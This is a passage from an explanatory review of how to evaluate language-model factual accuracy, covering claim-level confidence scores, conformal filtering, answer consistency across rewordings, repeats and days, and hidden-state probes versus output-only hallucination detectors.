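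- **Graph-based scoring.** A language model extracts the claims from every sample as well. The method links each claim to the samples that support it and scores the claim by how central it is in the resulting network.
- **Claim-QA.** A language model turns the claim into a question, the original model answers it several times, and the score depends on how well the answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues had used this approach to apply semantic entropy to biographies.

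The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models. The last column gives the number of extra model responses needed for an answer with 25 claims, using ten samples (five per question for claim-QA).

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography | Extra responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-response entailment | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 |
| Graph-based | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | 31 |
| Claim-QA | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 176 |

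Claim-response entailment was the best method or within 0.01 of the best for every model and dataset, and it needed the least computation among the methods that compare repeated answers. Bouchard and colleagues found that using more than five samples barely improved results. Stated confidence did worse than claim-response entailment and graph-based scoring but better than claim-QA, and it used a small fraction of the computation.

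Claim-QA did badly partly because a question made from a very small claim often has several correct answers. The claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" becomes "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but "comedian" and "writer" are also correct answers. The answers then disagree even if they are all correct. Farquhar and colleagues used larger claims and had better results.

When Bouchard and colleagues removed the riskiest half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. In an answer with 100 claims, that would remove about 23 of the 28 false claims, but also about 27 of the 72 true ones.

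These scores rank claims better than they estimate probabilities, and calibration error was rarely below 0.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged the claims by comparing them with Wikipedia, so some claims marked false may only have been missing from the article.

### Turning a score into a guarantee

Conformal methods turn a score that only ranks claims into a statement about error rates. The user chooses a target, such as 90% of answers containing no false claims. The method then finds a threshold and deletes every claim that scores at or below it.

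The threshold comes from a calibration set, a collection of answers whose claims people or a trusted checker have already marked true or false. For each answer, the method finds the lowest cutoff that would remove every false claim. Suppose an answer has true claims with confidence scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40, and a false claim with a score of 0.60. Its cutoff is 0.60, which also removes the true claim at 0.40.

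With n calibration answers and an allowed failure rate of α, the method sorts the n cutoffs from low to high and takes the one at position

⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 answers and a 90% target, this is the 90th lowest cutoff. The reason it works is simple. If a new answer comes from the same source as the other 99, its own cutoff is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in the combined list. The chance that it is no higher than the threshold is therefore at least 90%, and in that case every claim left in the answer is true.

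The score can come from disagreement between samples, stated confidence or comparison with a document. The guarantee holds even if the score is bad, but the threshold then has to be so high that few claims are kept. Higher targets also need more data. A 99% target needs at least 99 calibration answers, since with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list.

However, the guarantee holds only on average over all questions, so a method with a 90% rate overall could have a rate of 98% on easy questions and 60% on hard ones. An answer also counts as a success if the method has removed all its claims. Chen and colleagues found that at high targets the method often removed so much that the remaining text was of little use. They recommend reporting how many answers still contain any claims and how many still contain enough to answer the question.

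### Why a new model or subject breaks the guarantee

The calculation assumes exchangeability, meaning that new answers resemble the calibration answers closely enough that their order would not matter. Changing the model can violate this assumption even if the questions stay the same. Suppose 10% of one model's answers contain a false claim scoring above 0.7. A newer model that repeats its mistakes more consistently might have such claims in 25% of its answers. If the threshold stayed at 0.7, only 75% of the newer model's filtered answers would be free of errors, though the vendor might still advertise 90%.

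Chen and colleagues tested this with scores based on a supplied reference text. They filtered answers from Qwen3-4B using a threshold calibrated either on Qwen's own answers or on claims that GPT-4 had written for a 2024 study by Mohri and Hashimoto. With the GPT-4 claims, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest for mathematics. People had labelled the GPT-4 claims, whereas GPT-5-nano labelled Qwen's, so differences in labelling may explain part of the gap. Some scoring methods stayed on target but deleted many more true claims, and these methods behaved differently with other models.

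They also kept the model the same and replaced some of the true claims in its answers with plausible false ones. As the share of false claims rose to 10%, 25% and 50%, the share of error-free answers fell sharply below the target. Adding a similar proportion of false claims to the calibration set raised the share of error-free answers again, but it left many more answers empty, and in practice nobody knows the right proportion in advance.

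An evaluator therefore has to recalibrate for each model and subject, and again whenever a vendor updates its product, which may happen without notice. Calibrating for one subject need not be expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography for human fact-checking, so 99 calibration answers of that kind would cost roughly $400, but the total grows with each added subject.

Recalibration also makes models easier to compare. An evaluator can hold every model to the same 90% target on the same subject, then rank the models by the share of true claims the filter keeps.

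## Measuring whether answers hold across rewordings, repeats and days

Someone who asks a chatbot about a refund deadline needs that one answer to be right. Average accuracy doesn't show whether the chatbot would also answer correctly an hour later or if the question were reworded. A fourth view is that evaluators should measure this stability directly. Methods based on disagreement also repeat questions, but they use variation as a sign that an answer is false. Evaluators who measure stability report the variation itself, and they usually know the right answers.

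Few tests measure whether answers stay consistent. In a comment to NIST, Princeton University argues that current benchmarks measure accuracy almost exclusively. The British consumer organisation Which? graded chatbots on five criteria, including accuracy, honesty and usefulness, but not consistency.

A model is consistent across repeats if it gets the same result each time it attempts the same task. It is consistent across rewordings if it gives the same answer to questions with the same meaning, and consistent over time if its answer stays the same from day to day as long as the facts haven't changed. A model that is always wrong can pass all three tests, so evaluators need to report correctness alongside each one.

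### Passing eight runs in a row

Suppose a model is right on 90% of runs. If it has an independent 90% chance of success on every run of every task, it will pass eight runs in a row on about 43% of tasks (0.9⁸). If it always fails the same 10% of tasks, it will pass all eight runs on the other 90%.

Pass^k is the share of tasks that a model passes on all k attempts, and pass@k is the share it passes at least once. Rabanser and colleagues also calculate outcome consistency, which is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the fraction of the model's runs at a task that succeed. The table shows what four invented models would score over a very large number of tasks and runs.

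| Model | Accuracy | pass^8 | pass@8 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of success on every task | 90% | 43% | Nearly 100% | 0.64 |
| Always fails the same 10% of tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| 50% chance of success on every task | 50% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 0 |
| Fails every task | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

A vendor that reports only pass@8 could make a model that succeeds at random half the time look nearly perfect. Outcome consistency can hide low accuracy, as the last row shows. Accuracy and pass^8 together give a buyer most of the information they need.

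Two runs per task are enough to tell the two 90% models apart, because the one with independent errors will pass once and fail once on about 18% of tasks, while the other never will. But two runs don't predict how often a model will pass many times in a row. Suppose one model always passes 80% of tasks and passes the rest half the time, while another never passes about 5% of tasks and has a 94% chance of passing each of the others. Both average about 90%, and both change their result between two runs on about 10% of tasks. But the first passes eight runs in a row on about 80% of tasks, and the second on about 60%. Measuring reliability over eight runs therefore requires at least eight runs per task.

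Independent errors are also easier to correct. If a user can ask five times and take the majority answer, the model with a 90% chance of being right on every task is right 99% of the time, while the model that always fails the same tasks stays at 90%. Repeated asking doesn't help when the model acts on its first answer, for example by issuing a refund.

### Rewording the question

Early measures of consistency across rewordings counted two answers as the same only if their words matched. Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, compared meanings instead. The evaluator asks a question in n different ways and has a classifier decide whether each pair of answers agrees. The score is

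agreeing pairs / [n(n − 1) / 2]

If four of five answers agree and the fifth differs from all of them, 6 of the 10 pairs agree and the score is 0.6.

Raj and colleagues tested this on 3,962 rewordings of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. Three volunteers judged 903 pairs of answers. Scores from an entailment classifier had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the volunteers' judgments, compared with 0.15 for a measure that counted shared names.

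The paper concludes that consistency and accuracy are unrelated, based on weak or near-zero correlations between the two in the answers of one small model, OPT-2.7B. Across models, however, GPT-3, tested on 100 of the questions, was both the most accurate and the most consistent. The results show that a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. When OPT-2.7B always chose the most probable next token, 38% of its answer pairs agreed, by one measure, and its accuracy was 35%. When it chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, agreement fell to 14% but accuracy rose to 40%. A consistency score therefore depends partly on settings that the vendor may control.

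*Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Model Knowledge* (Wang, Haddow and colleagues, 2023) found that wording had large effects on 12 downloadable models, tested on 931 facts about which country a place is in. Vicuna-7B was right on 73% when it answered a question and on 35% when it completed a sentence. Putting the name of a wrong country before the question cut its accuracy from 73% to 17%. BLOOMZ-1b1 was very consistent but showed no useful knowledge. It judged 99.9% of false statements correctly but only 0.1% of true ones, so it must have rejected almost every statement.

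The paper's own metric, MONITOR, measures how much the probability a model assigns to the correct answer changes with the prompt. The evaluator first records this probability when the prompt includes the correct answer as a hint, then measures how much it changes when the prompt is reworded with no hint and when it includes a misleading hint. In one example, the probability of "Switzerland" fell from 0.489 to 0.015. MONITOR combines the average changes in these two conditions with a term for their interaction, then divides by the average probability with the correct hint. Lower scores are better.

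This method can detect weak knowledge of a fact before the model's answer changes. But it needs access to the model's output probabilities, so the study covered only downloadable models. MONITOR's correlation with average accuracy was 0.846, so it is a fairly good substitute for a full accuracy study and takes about a third of the computing time. The correlation also suggests that MONITOR adds less information beyond accuracy than a separate measure of reliability should.

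### The reliability of AI agents

Inconsistency matters more when a model can take actions. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an AI customer service agent approves a refund on three attempts and denies the same request on two others. Two customers with identical claims could get different decisions.

The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web browsing and file handling, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. They attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The team also reworded instructions, altered data formats and deliberately made tools fail, and asked the agents to rate their confidence after each task.

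| Dimension | What the team measured | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, actions and costs were similar across runs | Outcome consistency was low for all models. Agents chose similar actions but in different orders. |
| Robustness | Accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 | Most agents coped well with tool failures and new formats. Sensitivity to rewording varied widely. |
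| Predictability | Whether confidence matched the success rate and separated successes from failures | Newer models were better calibrated. Their ability to separate successes from failures generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. |
| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how serious the violations were | Newer models broke fewer rules. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations. |

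The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because an average could hide rare but catastrophic failures. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

Part of this gap may come from the metrics. If an agent's success rate on a hard task rises from 10% to 50%, its outcome consistency on that task falls from 0.64 to 0, even though the agent has become more useful. The study found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. The smaller models may also have scored as consistent because they failed the hard tasks every time. Pass^k doesn't have this problem, because it never falls when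 an agent's success rates rise.

The robustness score can also miss instability. If an agent passes tasks 1 to 80 out of 100 with the original wording and tasks 21 to 100 with a new one, its accuracy is 80% both times and its robustness score is a perfect 1, even though rewording changed the result on 40 tasks. Comparing results task by task would reveal these changes.

Running each task only five times can also inflate consistency scores. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0 for outcome consistency, but its expected score with five runs is 0.20. The test tasks can also contain errors. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found mistakes in the other 24. Agents looked better calibrated on the corrected set, since a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident.

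In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier draft covering 14 models, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss why their conclusions might be wrong. If accuracy becomes high enough, unpredictable failures might be rare enough to tolerate, though they think high-stakes autonomous work would require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They reject a straight-line extension of the trend, which would give 100% reliability in three years, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. That is plausible, but two benchmarks and two years of models are not enough to establish it.

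Pan and colleagues add two dimensions, recoverability and governability, for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory. They also recommend variance component analysis, which separates differences between agents from differences in how well each agent suits particular tasks. Suppose agent A succeeds on 90% of refunds and 50% of bookings, and agent B does the reverse. A beats B by 78% to 62% on a test with 70% refunds and 30% bookings, but B wins by the same margin if those proportions are reversed. Neither agent is better overall, so a buyer should choose according to the work they need done.

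### Full Fact's ten weeks of daily questions

Full Fact puts questions to chatbots every day, which tests whether their answers stay stable over time. Its first assessment covers ten weeks of answers. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and says testing began in mid-July 2026.

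Staff checked the answers to 22 questions by hand, including questions about voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They used five criteria:

- factuality, which includes representing the evidence correctly
- transparency about sources and uncertainty
- timeliness, meaning that the information is current
- consistency over time and between wordings
- civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratically important questions

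The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive ones, but they repeatedly gave outdated answers. According to TRT Haber, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Several correctly said on some days that England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but said 2022 on other days.

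A consistent answer can become outdated. A chatbot that named Starmer as prime minister every day from July to September would have been consistent but wrong every time after Burnham took office. A test that runs for weeks therefore needs a date-stamped reference answer for each question, and should count a change in the chatbot's answer as an inconsistency only if the correct answer has stayed the same.

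Several chatbots also presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, even though the rules in question differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Such an answer can be true for most users and still mislead someone in Scotland. Repeating the question would not reveal the mistake if the chatbot omitted the same caveat every day.

The test uses only 22 questions, although five chatbots answering them every day for 70 days would produce 7,700 answers. If a chatbot gets 19 of the questions right, it scores 86%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 95%. That interval assumes the questions are a random sample of what people ask, whereas Full Fact's range from simple facts to contested civic topics. Asking the same questions for another ten weeks would show more precisely how stable the answers are, but not how well the chatbot answers other questions.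 The results are good evidence that these failures happen, but only weak evidence of how common they are or which chatbot is best.

The CitizenQuery benchmark from the ODI, a British research institute, is far broader, with over 22,000 question-and-answer pairs about government in the UK. But the pairs were generated automatically from government web pages, and nobody could check repeated answers to that many questions by hand. An evaluator could combine the two approaches by drawing a few hundred questions at random from a large set, asking them all once, and repeating a smaller random sample every day.

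### Distinguishing an update from noise

Vendors can change a chatbot's model, instructions or search tool without telling users. If a tester asks a question once a day and gets a wrong answer on Sunday and a right one on Monday, they can't tell whether the vendor fixed something overnight or the chatbot's answers vary from one request to the next.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the variation. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero wherever the vendor allowed, and outcomes still differed between runs. They attribute such differences to small rounding effects in the computation, which can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. Most users of a chat product can't change the temperature.

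New evidence can also change an answer. In a separate trial about false claims circulating online, Full Fact identified 39 major errors by AI chatbots in five months. Some of the chatbots gave corrected answers days later, often citing the charity's own articles. A simple consistency score would penalize those corrections.

An evaluator can narrow down the cause by asking each question several times a day and recording the sources that the chatbot cites.

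| Cause | Likely pattern |
|---|---|
| Random variation | Answers differ as much within a day as between days |
| Update to the model or its settings | Answers to many unrelated questions change on the same day and stay changed |
| New or altered web pages | Answers on one topic change, along with the sources cited |

Suppose a chatbot answers a question correctly in 3 of 10 attempts on Sunday and 9 of 10 on Monday. If nothing had changed, a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time. But an evaluator who compares each day with the next for 22 questions over 70 days makes 1,518 comparisons per chatbot, so chance alone could produce as many as 30 such gaps. A shift on one question is therefore weak evidence of an update unless it persists or other questions shift on the same day.

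As a control, the evaluator can also run an open-weight model on their own computer, with fixed settings and the same web search, and ask it the same questions. No vendor can update that model, so if its answers change on the same day as the chatbot's, a change on the web is a more likely cause than an update to the chatbot. This works only for topics where both systems find similar pages.

An evaluator measuring what users received should count all of these changes, whatever their cause, because the cause makes no difference to a person who got a wrong answer. It does matter for predicting next week's answers. Random errors will probably continue at the same rate, while an update can make ten weeks of results obsolete overnight. A buyer who depends on such results should therefore ask for a contract that requires notice of updates, and repeat the test after each one.

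## Reading the model's internals, and what output-only methods lose

Most of the methods described so far judge a model by the text it returns. A fifth view is that this ignores useful evidence. A model's hidden states, the numbers its layers compute, may contain information about whether an answer is true that does not appear in the text. If they do, evaluators who use only methods that work on every model will miss errors they could catch with access to the model's internals.

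A single answer may not show whether it is true. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) studies detectors that are given only a question and one answer. They use a sentence encoder, which turns texts into vectors and places texts on similar subjects close together. Marín predicts that such a detector cannot distinguish "Sydney" from "Canberra" as the capital of Australia, because both answers fit the question equally well and the encoder is not trained to separate true statements from false ones. This working hypothesis applies only to sentence encoders, and a method that checks answers against a reference source could still catch the error.

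Repeated sampling also fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, but Tan and colleagues found that classifiers trained on hidden states could still detect some of those errors.

### How to train a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states. To build one, an evaluator follows these steps:

1. Run the model on a large set of questions with known answers, and save the hidden states from one or more layers.
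2. Label each of the model's answers true or false by comparing it with the known answer.
3. Reduce the saved states to a list of fixed length, for example by averaging them over all the tokens.
4. Train the classifier to predict the labels, and test it on answers it has not seen.

Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA (2023) is one of the simplest probes. The version Li and colleagues tested reads the model's final layer with a small neural network that has two hidden layers.

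In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) probe a middle layer instead. They argue that the last layers prepare the choice of the next token and may discard information about confidence that this choice doesn't need. GPT-4o labelled the answers used to train the probe. On trivia questions answered by Qwen-2.5-7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.78 for semantic entropy. Running it takes less than 0.1% of the computation needed to generate one token.

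The probe can also run before the model has written anything. It had an AUROC of 0.87 on the same test using only the hidden states from the question. A company could use this to send risky questions to a stronger model without making other users wait. But a probe that runs this early must be predicting which questions this model tends to get wrong, because there is no statement yet that could be false.

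The comparison with semantic entropy somewhat favors the probe, because Bhatnagar and colleagues report the probe's best layer for each combination of model and dataset, while semantic entropy has no layer to choose. When they fixed the layer, trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on others, AUROC was still mostly between 0.75 and 0.93. These tests show that a probe can carry over to new questions, but they all used the same Qwen model, so they don't show whether it can carry over to a new one.

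### Why a probe fits only one model

A classifier built for Qwen-2.5-7B's hidden states cannot accept Llama-3.1-8B's, because Qwen represents each token with 3,584 numbers and Llama with 4,096. Hidden states of the same size would not be enough, because training starts from random values and nothing makes the 500th number in one model play the same role as the 500th in another.

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, measured how well probes transfer between models. They converted hidden states from different models to a common size, trained a classifier on one model's states and tested it on another's. Across five pairs of models, AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing.

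They also checked whether two models represent the same answers as similar. For each of 5,000 examples, they used each model's hidden states to list the 10 most similar examples. The two models' lists shared only 3% to 11% of their entries. Random lists would share about 0.2%, so the models' internal representations are somewhat related, but too different for a classifier trained on one to work on the other.

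To find a more stable signal, Deng and colleagues then used the distances between tokens' vectors to weight the hidden states before averaging them. These distances don't depend on what each position in the vector means. The overlap between the lists rose to between 17% and 30%, and the AUROC on a new model rose to between 0.62 and 0.67. Perplexity, which treats improbable text as risky, had an AUROC of about 0.63. The simple transferred probe was still worse than semantic entropy, which needs no training and had an AUROC of about 0.75.

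The full CHORD method also uses relations between layers and between parts of each vector, and learns which of these relations matter. During training, it repeatedly treats one of the available models as if it were new. Deng and colleagues tested CHORD on eight models from the Llama, Ministral and Qwen families, and report that it transfers better than the other methods they tested. CHORD could save an evaluator the work of labelling each new model's answers, but it needs the new model's hidden states, so it can't be used on a closed model.

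*HACK* (2025) found that different models hallucinate on different questions. A probe trained on examples specific to a model detected that model's hallucinations better than one trained on a general set of examples. Changing the prompt style had a much smaller effect, reducing performance by less than 5%.

Detectors based on token probabilities may transfer more easily. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) describes GURI, a trained detector that uses the same random codes to represent tokens from every model. On a new model, without further training, GURI beat that model's own confidence score in 17 of 18 tests, while LOS-Net, an earlier trained detector, did so in only 7. When the dataset changed as well as the model, GURI no longer reliably beat the confidence score, which needs no training. Evaluators usually face both changes at once, since a new customer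 may have a new model and new kinds of question.

### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

The broadest evidence on what output-only methods lose comes from OpenHalDet, in which Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on the same answers to 17 datasets. The main tests used four open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Detectors that need training could use 60% of each dataset for it.

The table gives average AUROC over the 17 datasets. "Best" means the single detector with the highest average for that model.

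| Model | Output-only: average | Output-only: best | Probabilities: average | Probabilities: best | Internals: average | Internals: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.661 | 0.693 | 0.665 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.676 | 0.719 | 0.678 | 0.732 | 0.690 | 0.784 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.606 | 0.625 | 0.646 | 0.718 | 0.650 | 0.757 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.618 | 0.627 | 0.652 | 0.706 | 0.658 | 0.757 |

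On Llama-3.2-3B, the best internal detector is well ahead of every other detector, even though the family averages show no benefit from internal access. The averages are misleading because a user needs only one detector, and the internal family mixes very good and very poor ones. Its eight members range from 0.567 for CCS, which learns without labels, to 0.755 for MIND, a probe on the final layer.

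Picking the best detector from each family can mislead in the other direction, because the eight internal detectors have more chances of a lucky high score than the four output-only ones (counting two versions of SelfCheckGPT separately). Luck is not the main explanation here, though, since SAPLMA and MIND each had a higher average than every output-only and probability-based detector on all four models.

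The best internal detector therefore beats the best output-only one by about 0.06 on the Llama models and 0.13 on the Qwen models. On the Qwen models, token probabilities alone recover 60% to 70% of that difference. The best probability-based detector on these models is self-evaluation, which works like P(True). A vendor could share these probabilities without revealing its model's weights.

How much output-only methods lose depends heavily on the task. The loss is largest for tool use, where a model has to choose a software function and fill in its inputs. The best internal detectors had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 on that test, and the best output-only ones 0.69 to 0.79. But for news summaries written by Llama-3.2-3B, the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT, an output-only method, scored 0.70 and the best internal detector 0.62.

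It also depends on the model. PRISM, a probe that uses a special prompt to bring out truth-related information in the hidden states, had an AUROC of 0.802 on retrieval-augmented answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 0.620 on those from Llama-3.2-3B. The ranking of probes can even reverse:

| Detector, on retrieval-augmented answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
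| PRISM (internals) | 0.802 | 0.620 | 0.603 | 0.690 |
| MIND (internals) | 0.652 | 0.629 | 0.792 | 0.837 |
| SelfCheckGPT, text similarity version (output-only) | 0.700 | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.541 |

A company that chose PRISM after testing it on Llama-3.1-8B and then switched to Qwen3-8B would have the wrong probe, even after retraining it. The output-only method's performance varies almost as much across models, so working from text alone does not make a detector stable.

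Li and colleagues also tested Llama-3.3-70B on seven of the datasets. The text similarity version of SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.74 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.67 with the larger model. The average score for stated confidence rose from 0.68 to 0.71, making it the best output-only method for the larger model. The gap between the best internal and the best output-only detector grew from 0.07 to 0.09. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that larger models make fewer errors that disagreement can reveal, but the comparison covers only one pair of models.

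### How far to trust these results

GPT-4o-mini labelled every answer by comparing it with reference answers, even when the answer was a computer program that an evaluator could have run. Labelling errors affect trained and untrained detectors differently. If GPT-4o-mini tends to mark long answers as wrong, a probe trained on its labels can learn the same bias, which will raise its test score because GPT-4o-mini also labelled the test answers. An untrained detector doesn't get this advantage.

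Some scores are also too high. Li and colleagues decided whether a high or low detector output meant "risky" after seeing the test results, so no detector could score below 0.5. This matters most for small datasets. With Llama-3.2-3B, the HumanEval programming test had only 33 answers, and a detector that guessed at random would average about 0.59 on it under this rule.

The published tables also seem to contain copying errors. HaloScope, an internal detector, has the same AUROC to four digits for two Llama models on 9 of the 17 datasets. HaloScope performs poorly on both models, so this has little effect on the conclusions about the best detectors.

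A more serious problem is that the results change with the test set-up. Four researchers worked on both OpenHalDet and CHORD, and both papers report results for Llama-3.2-3B on some of the same datasets:

| Detector and dataset | OpenHalDet | CHORD |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy, trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Perplexity, trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.83 | 0.64 |

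Deng and colleagues count abstentions as truthful, while Li and colleagues exclude them, which may explain part of the difference. Two of these three differences are larger than the gap between internal and output-only detectors, so buyers should compare detectors only within one study.

The benchmark also includes no closed models and no models near the current frontier. Internal detectors can't run on closed models without the model developers' help, so outsiders can't measure what output-only methods lose on the models that most people use.

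### What each kind of signal costs

Li and colleagues timed the detectors on Llama-3.2-3B, using up to 100 examples from each of four datasets. The times below exclude the time spent generating the model's original answer.

| What the evaluator collects | Detector | Extra model responses per answer | Seconds per 100 answers | Labelled answers for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Perplexity | 0 | 4.5 | No |
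| Hidden states | SAPLMA | 0 | 4.6 | Yes |
| Hidden states | MIND | 0 | 84 | Yes |
| A confidence number | Stated confidence | 1 (about 3 tokens) | 11 | No |
| The model's judgment of its answer | Self-evaluation | 1 (about 68 tokens) | 174 | No |
| Five more answers | SelfCheckGPT, text similarity version | 5 (about 224 tokens in total) | 444 | No |

SelfCheckGPT took almost 100 times as long as SAPLMA, nearly all of it spent generating the extra answers. The true ratio is probably smaller, because SAPLMA's time probably leaves out some of the work of extracting hidden states. SAPLMA and MIND both read these from the final layer, but MIND took 18 times as long as SAPLMA.

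The timings leave out the time needed to label answers. The TriviaQA test set for this model had 1,964 answers, a fifth of the data, which left about 5,900 available for training. At one minute each, a person would need almost 100 hours to label them. A judge model can label them in far less time when the questions have reference answers, but then the probe is trained on the judge's mistakes. Each new model also needs new labels.

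Which method is cheaper therefore depends on how many answers are checked per model. A company that checks a million answers a month from one open-weight model can spread the cost of a probe's labels over all of them, while sampling would require generating five million extra answers a month. An evaluator who checks 500 answers from each of 20 models would spend far more on training 20 probes than on sampling.

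### When automatic detection is possible at all

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical reason to think that labels are essential. They consider a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. One of them is the real world, but it isn't identified to the detector. The detector receives the real world's true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the model would produce a given statement. After each step, it guesses whether the model ever produces a false statement. The detector succeeds if its guesses eventually become correct and stay correct.

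Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when a learner could identify the real world from the same true statements. In one direction, a learner that has identified the real world can check the model's statements against it. In the other direction, suppose a working detector exists. The learner takes a list of candidate worlds and discards any that lack a true statement it has already seen. It then runs the detector on each remaining world, treating that world's statements as if a model had produced them. The detector eventually flags every world containing statements that are false in reality, so the first world left on the list is the real one.

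Identification of this kind, which E. Mark Gold studied in 1967, is impossible for most collections of worlds. An example based on his argument shows why. All statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world 1, only statement 1 is true; in world 2, only statements 1 and 2 are true; and so on. In one more world, every statement is true. The model being tested will produce any statement.

Suppose the detector is shown statement 1 repeatedly. It must eventually guess that the model hallucinates, because that would be the right answer in world 1. It is then shown statement 2 repeatedly until it guesses hallucination again, then statement 3, and so on. If this continues forever, every statement appears, so the real world is the final one and the model never hallucinates. The detector has therefore guessed wrong infinitely many times.

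The paper's example does not show this, although Karbasi and colleagues say it does. In that example, the true statements in world *i* are the multiples of *i*. A detector can find *i* by taking the greatest common divisor of the examples so far, which eventually settles on *i*. It can then check whether the model's statements are multiples of *i*. This mistake does not affect the theorem.

Detection always works in the limit if the detector also receives false examples, so that it sees every possible statement with a correct label of true or false. The detector guesses that the model does not hallucinate until it sees a statement that is labelled false and that the model would produce. If the model hallucinates, such a statement must eventually appear.

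This supports labelling less than it seems. The proof relies on labels for every possible statement, whereas a probe has to learn from a few thousand labelled answers and generalize to new ones. The theorem also concerns whether a model ever produces a false statement. Every current language model does, and buyers need to know how often and in which answers. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong. They also suggest studying whether a detector could determine if the hallucination rate exceeds a chosen threshold, which would be much closer to what buyers need.

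The negative result also does not rule out detectors that use no labels. Semantic entropy assumes that wrong answers vary more than correct ones, and the theorem covers only detectors without an assumption of this kind. The theory does not involve hidden states. The detector needs only to find out what the model would produce, so the theory gives no reason to prefer internal access.

### Whether labels matter more than access

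OpenHalDet provides some evidence on this question because its internal detectors differ in how they use labels. The table shows their average AUROC over the four main models, with the best detector from each of the other two families for comparison.

| Detector | Access | Use of labels | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Internals | Trained on them | 0.755 |
| MIND | Internals | Trained on them | 0.753 |
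| PRISM | Internals | Trained on them | 0.721 |
| Self-evaluation | Probabilities | None | 0.698 |
| SEP | Internals | Trained on them | 0.682 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | Output-only | None | 0.655 |
| EigenScore | Internals | None | 0.624 |
| HaloScope | Internals | Used for tuning | 0.598 |
| ICR Probe | Internals | Trained on them | 0.595 |
| CCS | Internals | Used only to set the direction of the score | 0.587 |

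Access to the model's internals helped little without training on labels. EigenScore, HaloScope and CCS all did worse than SelfCheckGPT, which reads only text. The three best detectors use both internal access and labels. SEP also uses both, but it did worse than self-evaluation, which uses neither.

ICR Probe fits the pattern even less well, because it has both internal access and labels but did worse than SelfCheckGPT. It measures how the hidden states change from layer to layer, which seems to be a less useful signal than the states themselves. SEP was also inconsistent, averaging 0.78 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.62 on Qwen3-8B. So labels help only if the detector's inputs contain the right information.

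The number of labels matters too. In the timing runs, the probes had at most about 60 training examples per dataset. Average AUROC on the four datasets fell from 0.72 in the full benchmark to 0.58 for SAPLMA and 0.63 for MIND, while PRISM lost only 0.02. These figures are rough because each test set had only about 20 answers, but they suggest that some probes lose most of their advantage when labels are scarce.

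OpenHalDet doesn't show how well an output-only detector would do with the same labels, because Li and colleagues trained only internal detectors. Two studies described earlier suggest that it might do well. BEACON's classifier, trained on labelled answers with mostly text-based features, clearly beat semantic entropy alone. However, it did much worse when trained on one dataset at a time, which is how Li and colleagues trained their probes. In one of Tan and colleagues' tests, a classifier detected repeated errors slightly better using a larger open model's hidden states than using those of the model that had answered. If that result holds more widely, an outsider could get much of the benefit of a probe without access to the model being tested.

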